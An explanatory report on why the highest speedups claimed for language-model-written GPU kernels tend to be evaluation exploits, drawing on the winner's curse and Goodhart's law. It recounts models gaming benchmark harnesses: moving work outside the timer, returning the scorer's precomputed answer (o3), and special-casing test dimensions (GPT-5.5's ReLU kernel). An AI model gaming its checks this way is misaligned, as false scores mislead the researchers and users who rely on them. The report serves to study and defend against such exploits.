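# Why the largest reported speedups are often evaluation exploits

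## What is a speedup score, and how can it be false?

Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning by running kernels, small programs that each carry out one computation, such as a matrix multiplication. Faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run, but few engineers can write them well, so researchers have used language models to write them. They usually score a new kernel by its speedup, which is the running time of an existing implementation divided by the running time of the new kernel. A speedup of 2× means that the new kernel takes half the time. Typical speedups are modest, often well under 2×, but research groups occasionally announce 50× or 100×.

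The best-known announcement of that sort came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer. In this system, language models rewrite operations from PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, as kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quoted the company's claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, reported much smaller median speedups of 1.52× over the 186 tasks (out of 250) where the new kernel at least matched PyTorch, and 1.34× over all 250. The project page lists these medians next to peaks of 381× and 147×.

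Outsiders soon timed the kernels, and one found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150× ran about three times slower than PyTorch. The system had found a memory exploit, a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to identify it. They had already checked their top kernels for accuracy and obvious cheating but evidently missed the exploit. Within days the company apologised and admitted that the system could find other exploits in the tasks. Halfacree (2025) reprinted the statement in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a one-line digest of a Nikkei Asia report, the chief executive expects true gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1× to 2×.

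Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the corrected paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks, rather than re-measuring the February kernels, and got an average speedup of 3.13×. When they excluded every task they judged contaminated, the average fell to 1.49×. They flagged 88 of the 200 tasks, 74 of them because a language model judged the existing implementation inefficient. On their own stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, the best kernels reached about 2.5×.

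*EvoEngineer* (2025) reports an outside re-measurement of the released February kernels, and its starting figures match Sakana's for the 100 simplest tasks. On those tasks, the median speedup fell from 1.13× to 0.82×, which is slower than PyTorch, and the number of tasks with any gain fell from 63 to 22. When the same team rebuilt the system with the loophole closed, it got a median speedup of 1.10× and gains on 49 tasks. So the method does make some kernels faster, but the typical gain is far below a hundredfold.

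### From a timing to a score

The program that produces these numbers is the harness. It runs a submitted kernel, checks its output and times it. The existing implementation that serves as the yardstick is the baseline. The harness first makes up some input data, usually at random, and runs the baseline on it to get a reference answer. Then it runs the submission on the same data and compares the two answers. It can't demand that they agree to the last digit, because two correct programs may round differently, so the correctness check allows a small tolerance. If the submission passes, a timer measures both programs, normally over many repetitions, and the score is

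speedup = baseline running time ÷ submission's running time.

A speedup score is the baseline's recorded time divided by the submission's. If the baseline takes 12 milliseconds and the submission takes 8, the speedup is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5×. To score 100× on the same task, the submission would have to finish in 0.12 milliseconds. Saving the first 4 milliseconds raises the score to 1.5×, and saving the next 7.88 raises it to 100×, because the ratio grows rapidly as the recorded time approaches zero. A mistake that records a time close to zero therefore produces a very large score.

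Much of the work in this field, including Sakana's, uses KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. Each task is to replace a piece of PyTorch code with something faster. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes the three levels of tasks. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax (which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to one). Level 2 has 100 short chains of operations, where the gain comes mainly from fusing several steps into one kernel. Level 3 has 50 complete neural networks.

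*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) timed submissions against two baselines: PyTorch in its ordinary "eager" mode, which runs one operation after another, and torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. Its main measure, fast_p, counts the tasks on which a kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. A kernel at 1.1× therefore counts as much towards fast_1 as one at 110×. With one attempt per task, the models of early 2025 beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average.

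The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* page calls GPU programming a task with "strong verification mechanisms", since anyone can run the code on random inputs, compare the outputs and time it. This is easier than grading an essay, but the verification is only as strong as the inputs, tolerance and timer used.

### Why the number can be too high

Readers want to know the genuine speedup, which is the speedup a kernel achieves when it does the whole requested computation correctly within the timed interval. The score can be higher than this for several different reasons, which call for different remedies.

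Timing noise is the most innocent cause of a false score. Running times vary with temperature, clock speed and whatever else the machine is doing. In the example above, if the baseline happened to run slowly (13 milliseconds) and the submission quickly (7), the score would rise from 1.5× to almost 1.9×. More repetitions help, and *The FM Agent* (2025) describes raising KernelBench's timed runs from 10 to 128. But some timing error doesn't average out. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the benchmark, reported that dozens of tasks took only microseconds on a fast GPU, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time spent on the computation itself. If the launch takes 10 microseconds and the arithmetic 2, a kernel that does the arithmetic twice as fast scores only 1.09×. This error hides a real gain here, but in other cases it can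 produce a false one. The lab made the tasks bigger to reduce it.

With a weak baseline, the kernel does all the required work and the ratio is correct, but it doesn't measure what most people assume, a gain over the best code they could already have used. Lange and colleagues give the example of multiplying a matrix by a diagonal one, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. The result is each row of the first matrix multiplied by one number. The PyTorch version in KernelBench does a full matrix multiplication, and a kernel that skips the zeros scores 51×. Any competent programmer could get most of that speedup by rewriting the PyTorch. The choice of baseline can even determine whether a kernel counts as faster or slower. One layer-normalisation kernel in the table of highlights by Lange and colleagues is 7.84 times as fast as eager PyTorch but slower than torch.compile, at 0.69×. *How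 Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) measures speedup against the fastest of three baselines, which seems the right practice.

A degenerate task is one whose answer hardly depends on its input. One Level 2 task applies a softmax to a list with a single entry. Softmax outputs must add up to one, so the result is always one, and the heavy computation before that step doesn't affect it. A kernel that just writes the constant gets a 124× speedup. Lange and colleagues call this cheating, though one could argue that the kernel is correct for every possible input and that whoever set the task is at fault. Either way, the 124× doesn't measure how fast anyone can do the convolution earlier in the chain.

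The tolerance can also make a task degenerate. If the check accepts any error up to 0.01 and all the correct outputs lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Lange and colleagues screened for outputs in that range. The highlight tables in the original February paper contain four optimised kernels with speedups above 20× over eager PyTorch (roughly 21×, 57×, 84× and 85×), and the lists from the later screening flag the task behind each one.

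The remaining false scores come from exploits, which are submissions whose score comes from a flaw in the harness or its test inputs rather than from faster computation of the requested function. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that Sakana averaged its timings over 2,000 runs. That is enough to deal with noise, but it doesn't correct an exploit's score, because the exploit produces the same false number in every run.

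### What exploits do to the score

Some exploits move work outside the timed interval. The main processor hands a job to the GPU and continues without waiting for it to finish. If the clock stops at the handover, the example kernel may still compute the correct answer in 8 milliseconds but be recorded as taking 0.1, which raises its reported speedup from 1.5× to 120×.

Others return an answer that was computed earlier. The harness needs the correct answer for comparison, so that answer is somewhere in the machine. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, describes a clear case. Asked for a fast kernel, OpenAI's model o3 submitted a program that returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. The correctness check then compares the reference answer with itself, which no tolerance is strict enough to catch. Before the launch,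 Sakana had caught its own system similarly reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and Halfacree mentions that the company discarded those results.

A kernel can also give correct answers only on the test inputs. KernelBench as first released tested each task at a single input configuration, so a kernel could rely on a peculiarity of that configuration and fail on any other. This can resemble ordinary engineering, since programmers often tune kernels to particular sizes. Some of the legitimate kernels in the September paper lost their speed on new sizes but still gave correct answers. It seems reasonable to use that correctness to distinguish tuning from an exploit.

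Finally, a submission that looks like a new kernel can simply call PyTorch to do the work. If it makes the same calls as the baseline, its speedup is about 1×. *CudaForge* (2025) describes one such entry from a rival system, CUDA-L1, with a reported speedup of 1.006×. A speedup that small still counts as a success under any measure that requires only more than 1×. The speedup can also be very large where the baseline is weak, because a better choice of PyTorch call is then much faster without any new kernel.

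### How a score becomes a headline

Hardly anyone publishes the first kernel a model writes. The simplest procedure is best-of-N, which means generating N candidates, scoring them all, and keeping the one with the highest score. This raises the reported speedup even when nobody cheats. In METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), the best single model sped up code by 1.81×, and taking the best result from any model on each problem gave 2.01×. Reporting the best result is fair if the scores are true, since a user could select kernels the same way.

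Evolutionary search feeds earlier kernels back to the language models. Sakana's system drew 40 kernels for each task, in ten rounds of four, and each round showed the models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. A kernel that exploits a flaw in the harness can pass the check and look fast, so the models may be shown it as the fastest example. Reinforcement learning trains the model itself towards whatever scored well. *Kevin* (2025) reports that training of this kind raised a model's mean speedup from 0.53× to 1.10×. But when a score is wrong, the model is still trained towards it. For *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, researchers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab clipped any reward more than 1.5 standard deviations from the recent mean, so that freak timings wouldn't steer the model.

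People then select from the results again. Leaderboards put the highest score first, and press releases tend to do the same. Sakana's archive holds 30,615 kernels, of which 17,481 passed the correctness check and 8,690 beat eager PyTorch. The announcement led with the highest speedups in the archive. Such scores can be far from typical. In the February paper, DeepSeek-R1's translated kernels on Level 2 had a median speedup of 0.26×, so the typical one was about four times slower than PyTorch. The maximum was 112×, on a task that normalises numbers to have a mean of zero and then takes their mean, so the answer is always zero.

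Harness errors can make a kernel look worse or better than it is. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* includes three correct convolution kernels that at first seemed to be off by 140% because the test had given them different random weights from the reference. Errors like that keep good kernels off the leaderboard, while errors that inflate a score move a kernel toward the top. Statisticians call the general effect the winner's curse, in which the best-scoring candidate's score tends to overstate its true value.

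The rest of this report examines a stronger claim, that picking the highest speedup favours submissions that fool the harness over submissions that are really faster, and that this bias grows with more searching. If this is right, the largest reported speedups are also the most likely to be false.

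## Why does picking the best score pick the largest error?

AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* traces the term "winner's curse" to *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield. They tried to explain why oil companies had earned so little from drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which they had bought in sealed-bid auctions. The engineers reckoned that investment in the Gulf had returned less since 1950 than the local credit union paid.

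Thaler (1988) explains this in *The Winner's Curse*. Suppose companies are bidding for a tract of seabed that is worth the same to all of them, but nobody knows how much oil lies under it. Each company's experts are unbiased, so their estimates average out to the true value, but single estimates can be far too high or far too low. The company with the highest estimate will usually bid the most, so the winner tends to be the company whose experts overestimated the most. More bidders make this worse, because the highest of fifty estimates is usually further off than the highest of three. Capen and his colleagues wrote that a bidder who feels fine after beating two or three rivals should feel "ill" after beating 50.

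The errors in these auctions were probably large. In the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. It is less clear whether the winners lost money. Thaler describes one study of 1,223 Gulf leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that made different assumptions about oil prices and interest rates and found a profit. Even in the second study, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have done better by bidding less. According to the survey *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often hotly debated whether the curse exists. Much of that debate is about whether bidders expect the curse and lower their bids to allow for it. The arithmetic holds whether or not they do, and *On Competitive Bidding*, a 1975 paper that formally modeled the engineers' hypothesis, found that it held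 much more generally than the engineers had proposed.

Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In one the winner loses money, and in the milder one the winner makes less than estimated. The milder version fits kernels better, since a kernel that scores 1.5× may really be 1.4× as fast as the baseline, which is still a good result.

Picking the highest estimate can overstate the winner's value even when estimates are too low on average. Bazerman and Samuelson, whose experiment Thaler describes, ran 48 auctions in business-school classes for jars worth $8 each. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, a harness that slightly understates the speedup of most kernels can still overstate the speedup of the highest-scoring one.

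### The same effect without an auction

Take two kernels that are both truly 1.5× as fast as the baseline, and a timer that makes each score 10% too high or 10% too low with equal probability. Any single score is right on average. Now keep the higher of the two. It is too low only if both scores are low, which happens one time in four. The other three times it is too high, so the winner's score is 5% too high on average. With four kernels the winner's score is too low only one time in sixteen, and the average overstatement rises to 8.75%. The timer is exactly as accurate as before, and all of the bias comes from choosing. (It can never pass 10% in this example, however many kernels compete, because no score is ever off by more than that.)

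Decision researchers found the same problem. Harrison and March wrote in 1984 about "postdecision surprise", which Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, defines as a choice's actual value minus its predicted value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, "even if the value estimates are unbiased". They called this the optimizer's curse. It is the winner's curse with competing options in place of competing bidders, and the rest of this section calls both the winner's curse.

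Their simplest case has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the chooser expects 0.85 and gets zero. With thirty options, the gap is about two standard deviations, according to Muehlhauser's post.

The curse weakens when the options' true values are further apart, because the best option then often wins on merit. Smith and Winkler's correction to the paper (2007) shows this for three options. When their true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, those figures are 0.07 and 98%. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) So taking the top scorer can be sensible even when its score is too high,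 though the inflated score matters more to someone who wants to know how fast a kernel is than to someone who only wants a fast one to use.

### How much can noise add to a speedup?

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Speedups are ratios, so it helps to work with their natural logarithms, which turn errors that multiply into errors that add. The logarithm of 1 is zero, the logarithm of 1.1 is about 0.1, and the logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. Similarly, Capen told AAPG Explorer that the oil engineers used a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, partly because they had observed it in the bidding.

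The model assumes that

measured log-speedup = true log-speedup + noise.

The candidates' true values have a standard deviation of s. The noise is independent of the true values, averages zero and has a standard deviation of e. Both are normally distributed. The variance of the measured scores is then σ² = s² + e², and the share of that variance due to real differences is h² = s²/σ². This share is 1 if the harness makes no errors and 0 if the candidates are all equally good, as in Smith and Winkler's first case, where the ranking depends only on noise.

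Now generate K candidates and keep the best. Write κ_K for the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. On average the winner's score stands σ·κ_K above the average candidate's. Only the fraction h² of that lead is real, because in this model the best estimate of a candidate's true lead is h² times its measured lead. What is left over is the winner's curse:

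expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ_K.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove a slightly more general version and point out that animal breeders have long used the same rule. If a breeder selects the heaviest animals, their offspring are heavier than average, but only by a fraction of the parents' advantage. Breeders call this fraction heritability and write it as h².

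Suppose a search produces 16 kernels whose true log-speedups have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a typical score is off by about 10%. Then σ² = 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, which makes σ about 0.224 and h² 0.8. The expected overstatement is (1 − 0.8) × 0.224 × 1.77, or about 0.08, which is 8%. If the average candidate is as fast as the baseline, the winner will typically score 1.49× but have a true speedup of 1.37×.

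The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, because κ_K is only about 3.2 for a thousand candidates and 4.9 for a million, which gives overstatements of 16% and 24%. Averaging each timing over more runs reduces the overstatement quickly. Independent noise shrinks by the square root of the number of runs, so if ten runs leave a noise of 0.1, the 128 runs that *The FM Agent* used would leave about 0.03. With 16 candidates, the overstatement then falls from 8% to less than 1%.

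A cutoff has a similar effect even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes things worse by one standard deviation of noise, in a system that accepts it only if it appears to help. When such a change is accepted, its measured value is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. With a noise of 0.1, a kernel whose true speedup is 0.90× will appear to beat the baseline about one time in six, and when it does, it will typically score 1.05×. Counts of tasks with "any speedup" are therefore also subject to the curse, although the error in each score is small.

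Normal timing noise is far too small to explain a 100× overstatement. For it to overstate the best of 16 kernels a hundredfold, the typical timing would have to be wrong by a factor of about fourteen. The February kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150× was three times slower than PyTorch, so its score was too high by a factor of about 450. The natural log of 450 is about 6.1, which is 61 standard deviations if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and no search is long enough to produce an error that large from normal noise.

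### The curse in self-improving language models

Hu and Tang tested the model on systems that improve themselves by trial and error. In their main experiment, small language models from Alibaba's Qwen family rewrote their own instructions over 20 rounds. In each round, a language model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered incorrectly, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The system scored all four on a fixed set of test items, the selection set, and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they call for (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers by intent (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

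To find out how good the instructions were, Hu and Tang also scored them on 600 items held out from the selection. They wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and repeated each setting eight times. The scores are accuracies in percentage points, not speedups. The "gap" in the table is the final score on the selection set minus the accuracy on the held-out items.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 selection items | Gap, 16 items | Real gain, 256 selection items | Gap, 256 items |
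|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model, TREC | +13.7 | 17.3 | +24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7B model, TREC | +14.0 | 16.6 | +20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B model, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B model, GSM8K | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

With 16 selection items the final score was 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points too high. The Banking77 runs are the most worrying ones. With 16 items their selection scores rose by 12.5 points while the instructions got, if anything, slightly worse. The trouble isn't confined to home-made loops either. GEPA, an established program for optimising prompts, put its own improvement on Banking77 at 18.8 points when it had 16 items to select on, and the real improvement was 1.2. (That figure describes the score GEPA selects on. Its developers report their results on separate test items.)

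The model's assumptions held only in the first round, before the system began reusing its test items, and in that round it predicted the size of the error fairly well. For changes accepted on 16 items, a version of the formula that allows for the acceptance cutoff predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. On 64 items, it predicted 3.8 points and the observed average was 3.2. Predictions for individual tasks were off by several points in both directions, and some tasks had only four to six accepted changes, so these results show little more than agreement on average.

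Hu and Tang tried three stricter acceptance rules to avoid the curse, but over whole runs none of them beat simply keeping whatever scored best. One rule required a statistically significant improvement. Another chose the best candidate on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The third used earlier pilot runs to estimate how much of an apparent gain was likely to be real. With 16 items, the significance test was so strict that it accepted only two changes in eight TREC runs with the 1.5B model, and it ended 7.4 points behind the simple rule. The other two rules finished about two points behind on average, which could be chance.

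These results carry over to kernels only in part. Accuracy can't go above 100%, which limits how far it can be overstated, but a speedup has no fixed ceiling. The noise in Hu and Tang's experiment also came from having few test items rather than from an unsteady clock, and they didn't test any coding tasks. Their experiment does show that the scores reported during a search can rise steadily without any real improvement, even when there is no cheating.

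### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to measure the winner again and report only the new score. The old score was high partly because of luck, and there is no reason to expect the same luck again. Averaging the two scores would keep half of the bias, and reporting the best of several re-measured finalists would reintroduce it. Hu and Tang found that they could remove the bias by scoring the starting instruction and the latest one on 64 new items, which took about a tenth of the resources used by the search. For searches with 16 selection items, the typical error in the reported gain fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a fresh score can be unbiased but not very precise.

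The other remedy, shrinkage, needs no new measurement of the winner. It pulls every score towards the average:

corrected log-speedup = average + h² × (measured log-speedup − average).

In the earlier example h² is 0.8, so a winner that scores 1.49× is adjusted down to 1.37×, which is its true speedup on average. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of this adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It combines the measurements with a prior, which is a statement, made before anyone measures the options, of how good they are likely to be.

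If the noise is the same for every candidate, shrinkage lowers the scores but doesn't change their order. If some scores are noisier than others, the order can change. Suppose the average speedup is 1× and the true spread is 0.2, as before. Kernel A scores 1.49× with a noise of 0.3, perhaps because it runs for only a few microseconds, and kernel B scores 1.42× with a noise of 0.05. Shrinkage lowers A to 1.13× and B only to 1.39×, so B is the better bet, even though A would have ranked first on the leaderboard.

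One reader of Muehlhauser's post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use, which is a fair complaint about a one-off decision. A kernel search is easier because it produces many candidates, and we can estimate the prior from their scores. Repeated timings show how large the noise is, and subtracting its variance from the variance of the scores gives an estimate of how much their true performance varies. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Columbia University's statistical modelling blog, describes how the blogger and a co-author used it on the same problem a year after Smith and Winkler.

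Shrinkage does badly when all the candidates share an error. Across Hu and Tang's 151 runs with 16 selection items, it removed nearly all of the overstatement on average, but its error still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points for particular combinations of model and task. If the 16 items happen to suit all the new instructions, the instructions' scores rise together, and comparing them with each other won't reveal the error. A kernel search has the same weakness if it times the baseline only once. A slow baseline run inflates every speedup by the same factor, so the average that the scores shrink towards is too high.

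Both remedies therefore depend on the error not repeating in a new measurement, and what counts as a new measurement depends on the source of the error. Scoring Hu and Tang's winners again on the same 16 items would have produced almost the same inflated result, because the luck came from those items. For a kernel, a new measurement means timing both the kernel and the baseline again, preferably on another day or another machine. New timings help with errors caused by a busy processor or a warm chip, but both remedies would barely correct an exploit that produces the same false score on every run.

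## Why would exploits crowd out real gains at the very top?

Exploits can be rare among all the kernels a search produces and still account for most of its highest scores. To see how, treat the scores as a mixture. A share p of the kernels are exploits. The rest are genuine, meaning that their scores reflect the requested work, give or take some timing noise. Write E(t) for the fraction of exploits that score above a threshold t, and G(t) for the fraction of genuine kernels that do. Exploits scoring above t then make up p·E(t) of all the kernels, and genuine kernels scoring above t make up (1 − p)·G(t). So the chance that a kernel scoring above t is an exploit is

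p·E(t) / [p·E(t) + (1 − p)·G(t)].

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. The evidence here is the high score. The formula is easier to read as odds:

odds of an exploit = p/(1 − p) × E(t)/G(t).

The first factor measures how common exploits are overall, and it is the same at every threshold. Raising the threshold changes only the second factor, which depends on how fast E and G fall. If a higher threshold removes half of the exploits but 99% of the genuine kernels, the odds of an exploit rise fiftyfold.

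In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 of 100,000 kernels (1%) are exploits and the other 99,000 are genuine. The genuine speedups are lognormal with a median of 1.4× and a spread of 0.5 (the standard deviation of their natural logarithms), so about two thirds of them lie between 0.85× and 2.3×. The exploits' scores are also lognormal, with a median of 10× and a spread of 1.2, so about two thirds of them lie between 3× and 33×.

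| Score above | Exploits | Genuine kernels | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 972 | 74,200 | 1% |
| 2× | 910 | 23,500 | 4% |
| 5× | 718 | 540 | 57% |
| 10× | 500 | 4 | 99% |

Raising the speedup cutoff from 1× to 10× removes about half of the exploits but nearly all of the genuine kernels. The harness can still look fine to someone who spot-checks its results, because a random sample of 50 kernels would contain no exploits about 60% of the time.

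This result depends much more on the invented spreads than on the invented value of p. With a tenth as many exploits, their share of scores above 5× drops to 12%, but their share above 10× is still 92%. Even if only one kernel in 10,000 is an exploit, more than half of the scores above 10× are false. If genuine speedups had a spread of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the exploit share would not exceed about 12% at any threshold, because the genuine scores would then have the longer tail.

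A value of 1% for p is at least possible. *KernelBench-Verified* applied stricter tests to kernels from seven language models, and 453 of them still beat PyTorch. Two of the seven models then read the code, and the researchers confirmed four exploits among the kernels that both had flagged, or 0.9% of the 453. The stricter tests had already removed other exploits.

A single exploit can spoil the result of a search that keeps only its best kernel. If each candidate has a 1% chance of being an exploit, the chance that N candidates include at least one is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100. In the example, the best of 100 genuine kernels typically scores about 4.9×, and a single exploit would beat that about 70% of the time.

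### Why genuine speedups run out first

So far the different tails are only an assumption. The reason to expect them is that a genuine kernel has to do the work, and a GPU can only work so fast. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark, calculate the shortest possible running time as

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

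Engineers call a kernel's minimum possible running time the "speed of light." A genuine kernel's speedup can't exceed the baseline's running time divided by this minimum.

The highest speedup in *KernelBench-Verified*, 374×, came from an exploit and far exceeded that cap. The task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. None of the test inputs were negative, so the correct output was always the same as the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned any input of the size used in the test unchanged.

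The input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, or about 6.4 gigabytes. A genuine kernel has to read all of it and write the same amount. The H200 GPU used in the test can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. PyTorch's own ReLU also reads and writes everything once, so it probably runs close to that limit. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds, which is a guess, a perfect kernel would score 1.1×. A score of 374× would mean finishing in about 8 microseconds, but the GPU can move well under 1% of the data in that time.

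If the input doubles in size, the baseline and a genuine kernel both take twice as long, so the genuine speedup stays about the same. The exploit still takes 8 microseconds, so its score doubles to 748×. Scores also grow with input size for exploits that move work outside the timed interval. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) notes that the timer then measures little more than the overhead of launching the kernel, which doesn't depend on the size of the task. Making benchmark tasks bigger, as the Stanford lab did to reduce the effect of launch overhead, should therefore also raise the scores of exploits that skip the work.

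Returning a stored answer can be just as quick. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports "implausibly large" speedups from kernels that did this after the first run. Some kernels copy the stored answer instead, so their run time depends on the task, though usually less than the run time of the real work does. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps, while copying the result takes n², so the false speedup still grows with n. For ReLU, copying the answer moves as much data as computing it, so the exploit would gain almost nothing.

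Other exploits also produce modest scores. Lin and colleagues list kernels that calculate with less precision than the task requires. These kernels still do all the arithmetic, so they can only gain as much speed as the hardware gains from the lower precision. This is why the example gives exploits a wide range of scores, from barely above 1×, where they are hard to tell from ordinary kernels, to the hundreds.

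Genuine speedups can also be large when the baseline wastes a lot of time. *KernelBench-Verified* describes a GPT-5.5 kernel for GELU, a function applied to each number separately, that was 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and passed every test. The PyTorch version runs seven kernels in a row, each of which reads from memory and writes back to it. The new kernel reads and writes once, which cuts memory traffic by a factor of about seven. The size of the speedup reflects how much time the baseline wasted, and once that waste is removed, little further speedup is possible.

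On some tasks, however, the hardware limit still allows very large speedups. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10, on logarithmic scales) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the hardware limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still be more than ten times slower than the limit, in which case a genuine speedup of over 100× would be possible. The argument therefore holds only if genuine speedups of that size are much rarer than exploits that score as high. That is almost certain where the baseline is already well tuned, but it is an open question where the baseline is very slow.

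### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The general problem predates GPUs. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later restated this as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse under another name. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the measure and the goal no longer go together. Between 1× and 2×, a kernel's score is a good guide to its speed, but above 10× in the invented example, it mostly tells us that something has fooled the harness. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent manipulates the measure intelligently. (They also describe causal Goodhart, where the measure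 and the goal are correlated but raising one does nothing for the other, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.)

Kernel exploits are clearly extremal, and some may be adversarial. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial Goodhart aside because the models in its experiments weren't powerful enough for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for models that were. GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel checks for the exact dimensions of the test input and runs a correct ReLU on anything else. *KernelBench-Verified* calls this deliberate, which seems fair. But exploits can also arise without intent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that any sufficiently rich search space is bound to contain some options that work as adversarial strategies, and a blind search can find them. A model that looks for exploits will produce more of them, which raises p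 but doesn't change the formula.

Several papers have worked out how Goodhart's law depends on the tails of distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure as the goal plus an independent error and examines what happens to the goal as the selection threshold rises. Kernels most resemble the paper's cases in which the goal has a ceiling, since the hardware caps the true speedup. In these cases, if the error follows an exponential distribution, selection improves the goal up to a point and then makes no further difference. If the error follows a power law, which has a much thicker tail, the goal improves at first, then falls sharply, and ends up no better than with no selection. This happens in the case the paper plots even though the correlation between the measure and the goal over all candidates is above 0.9999.

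Suppose true speedups lie between 1× and 2× and the threshold is 300×. A kernel with a true speedup of 2× needs an error of 298 to reach the threshold, and a kernel at 1× needs 299. If the errors follow a power law, those two errors are almost equally likely, so the faster kernel is barely more likely to reach the threshold, and the kernels above it are close to a random draw. If the error distribution has a light enough tail, an error of 299 is far rarer than one of 298, so the faster kernel is still much more likely to reach the threshold.

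When the goal has no ceiling, the outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the thicker tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the top. If the error has the thicker tail, the correlation between the measure and the goal turns negative there.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for lognormal and power-law distributions. Suppose the error is independent of the true value and heavy-tailed (strictly, it must meet a slightly stronger condition), while the true values have a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail. Then, as the score threshold rises, the average true value of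 the candidates above it tends towards the average of all candidates, so selecting for very high scores yields almost no real improvement over choosing at random.

By contrast, if the error is independent of the true value and its tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true values have a finite mean but no upper limit, then the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit as selection gets stricter. Such error inflates the winner's score but doesn't ruin the selection. Normally distributed timing noise on the logarithmic scale is of this kind, so picking the fastest of many honestly timed kernels remains a good way to get a fast kernel. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post by two of the same authors, advises against optimising too hard if the error is heavy-tailed and recommends going "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed.

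Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a language model's answers, and both appeared to have light tails. We can't assume the same of errors in a speedup benchmark, because speedups are ratios whose denominator can shrink almost to nothing.

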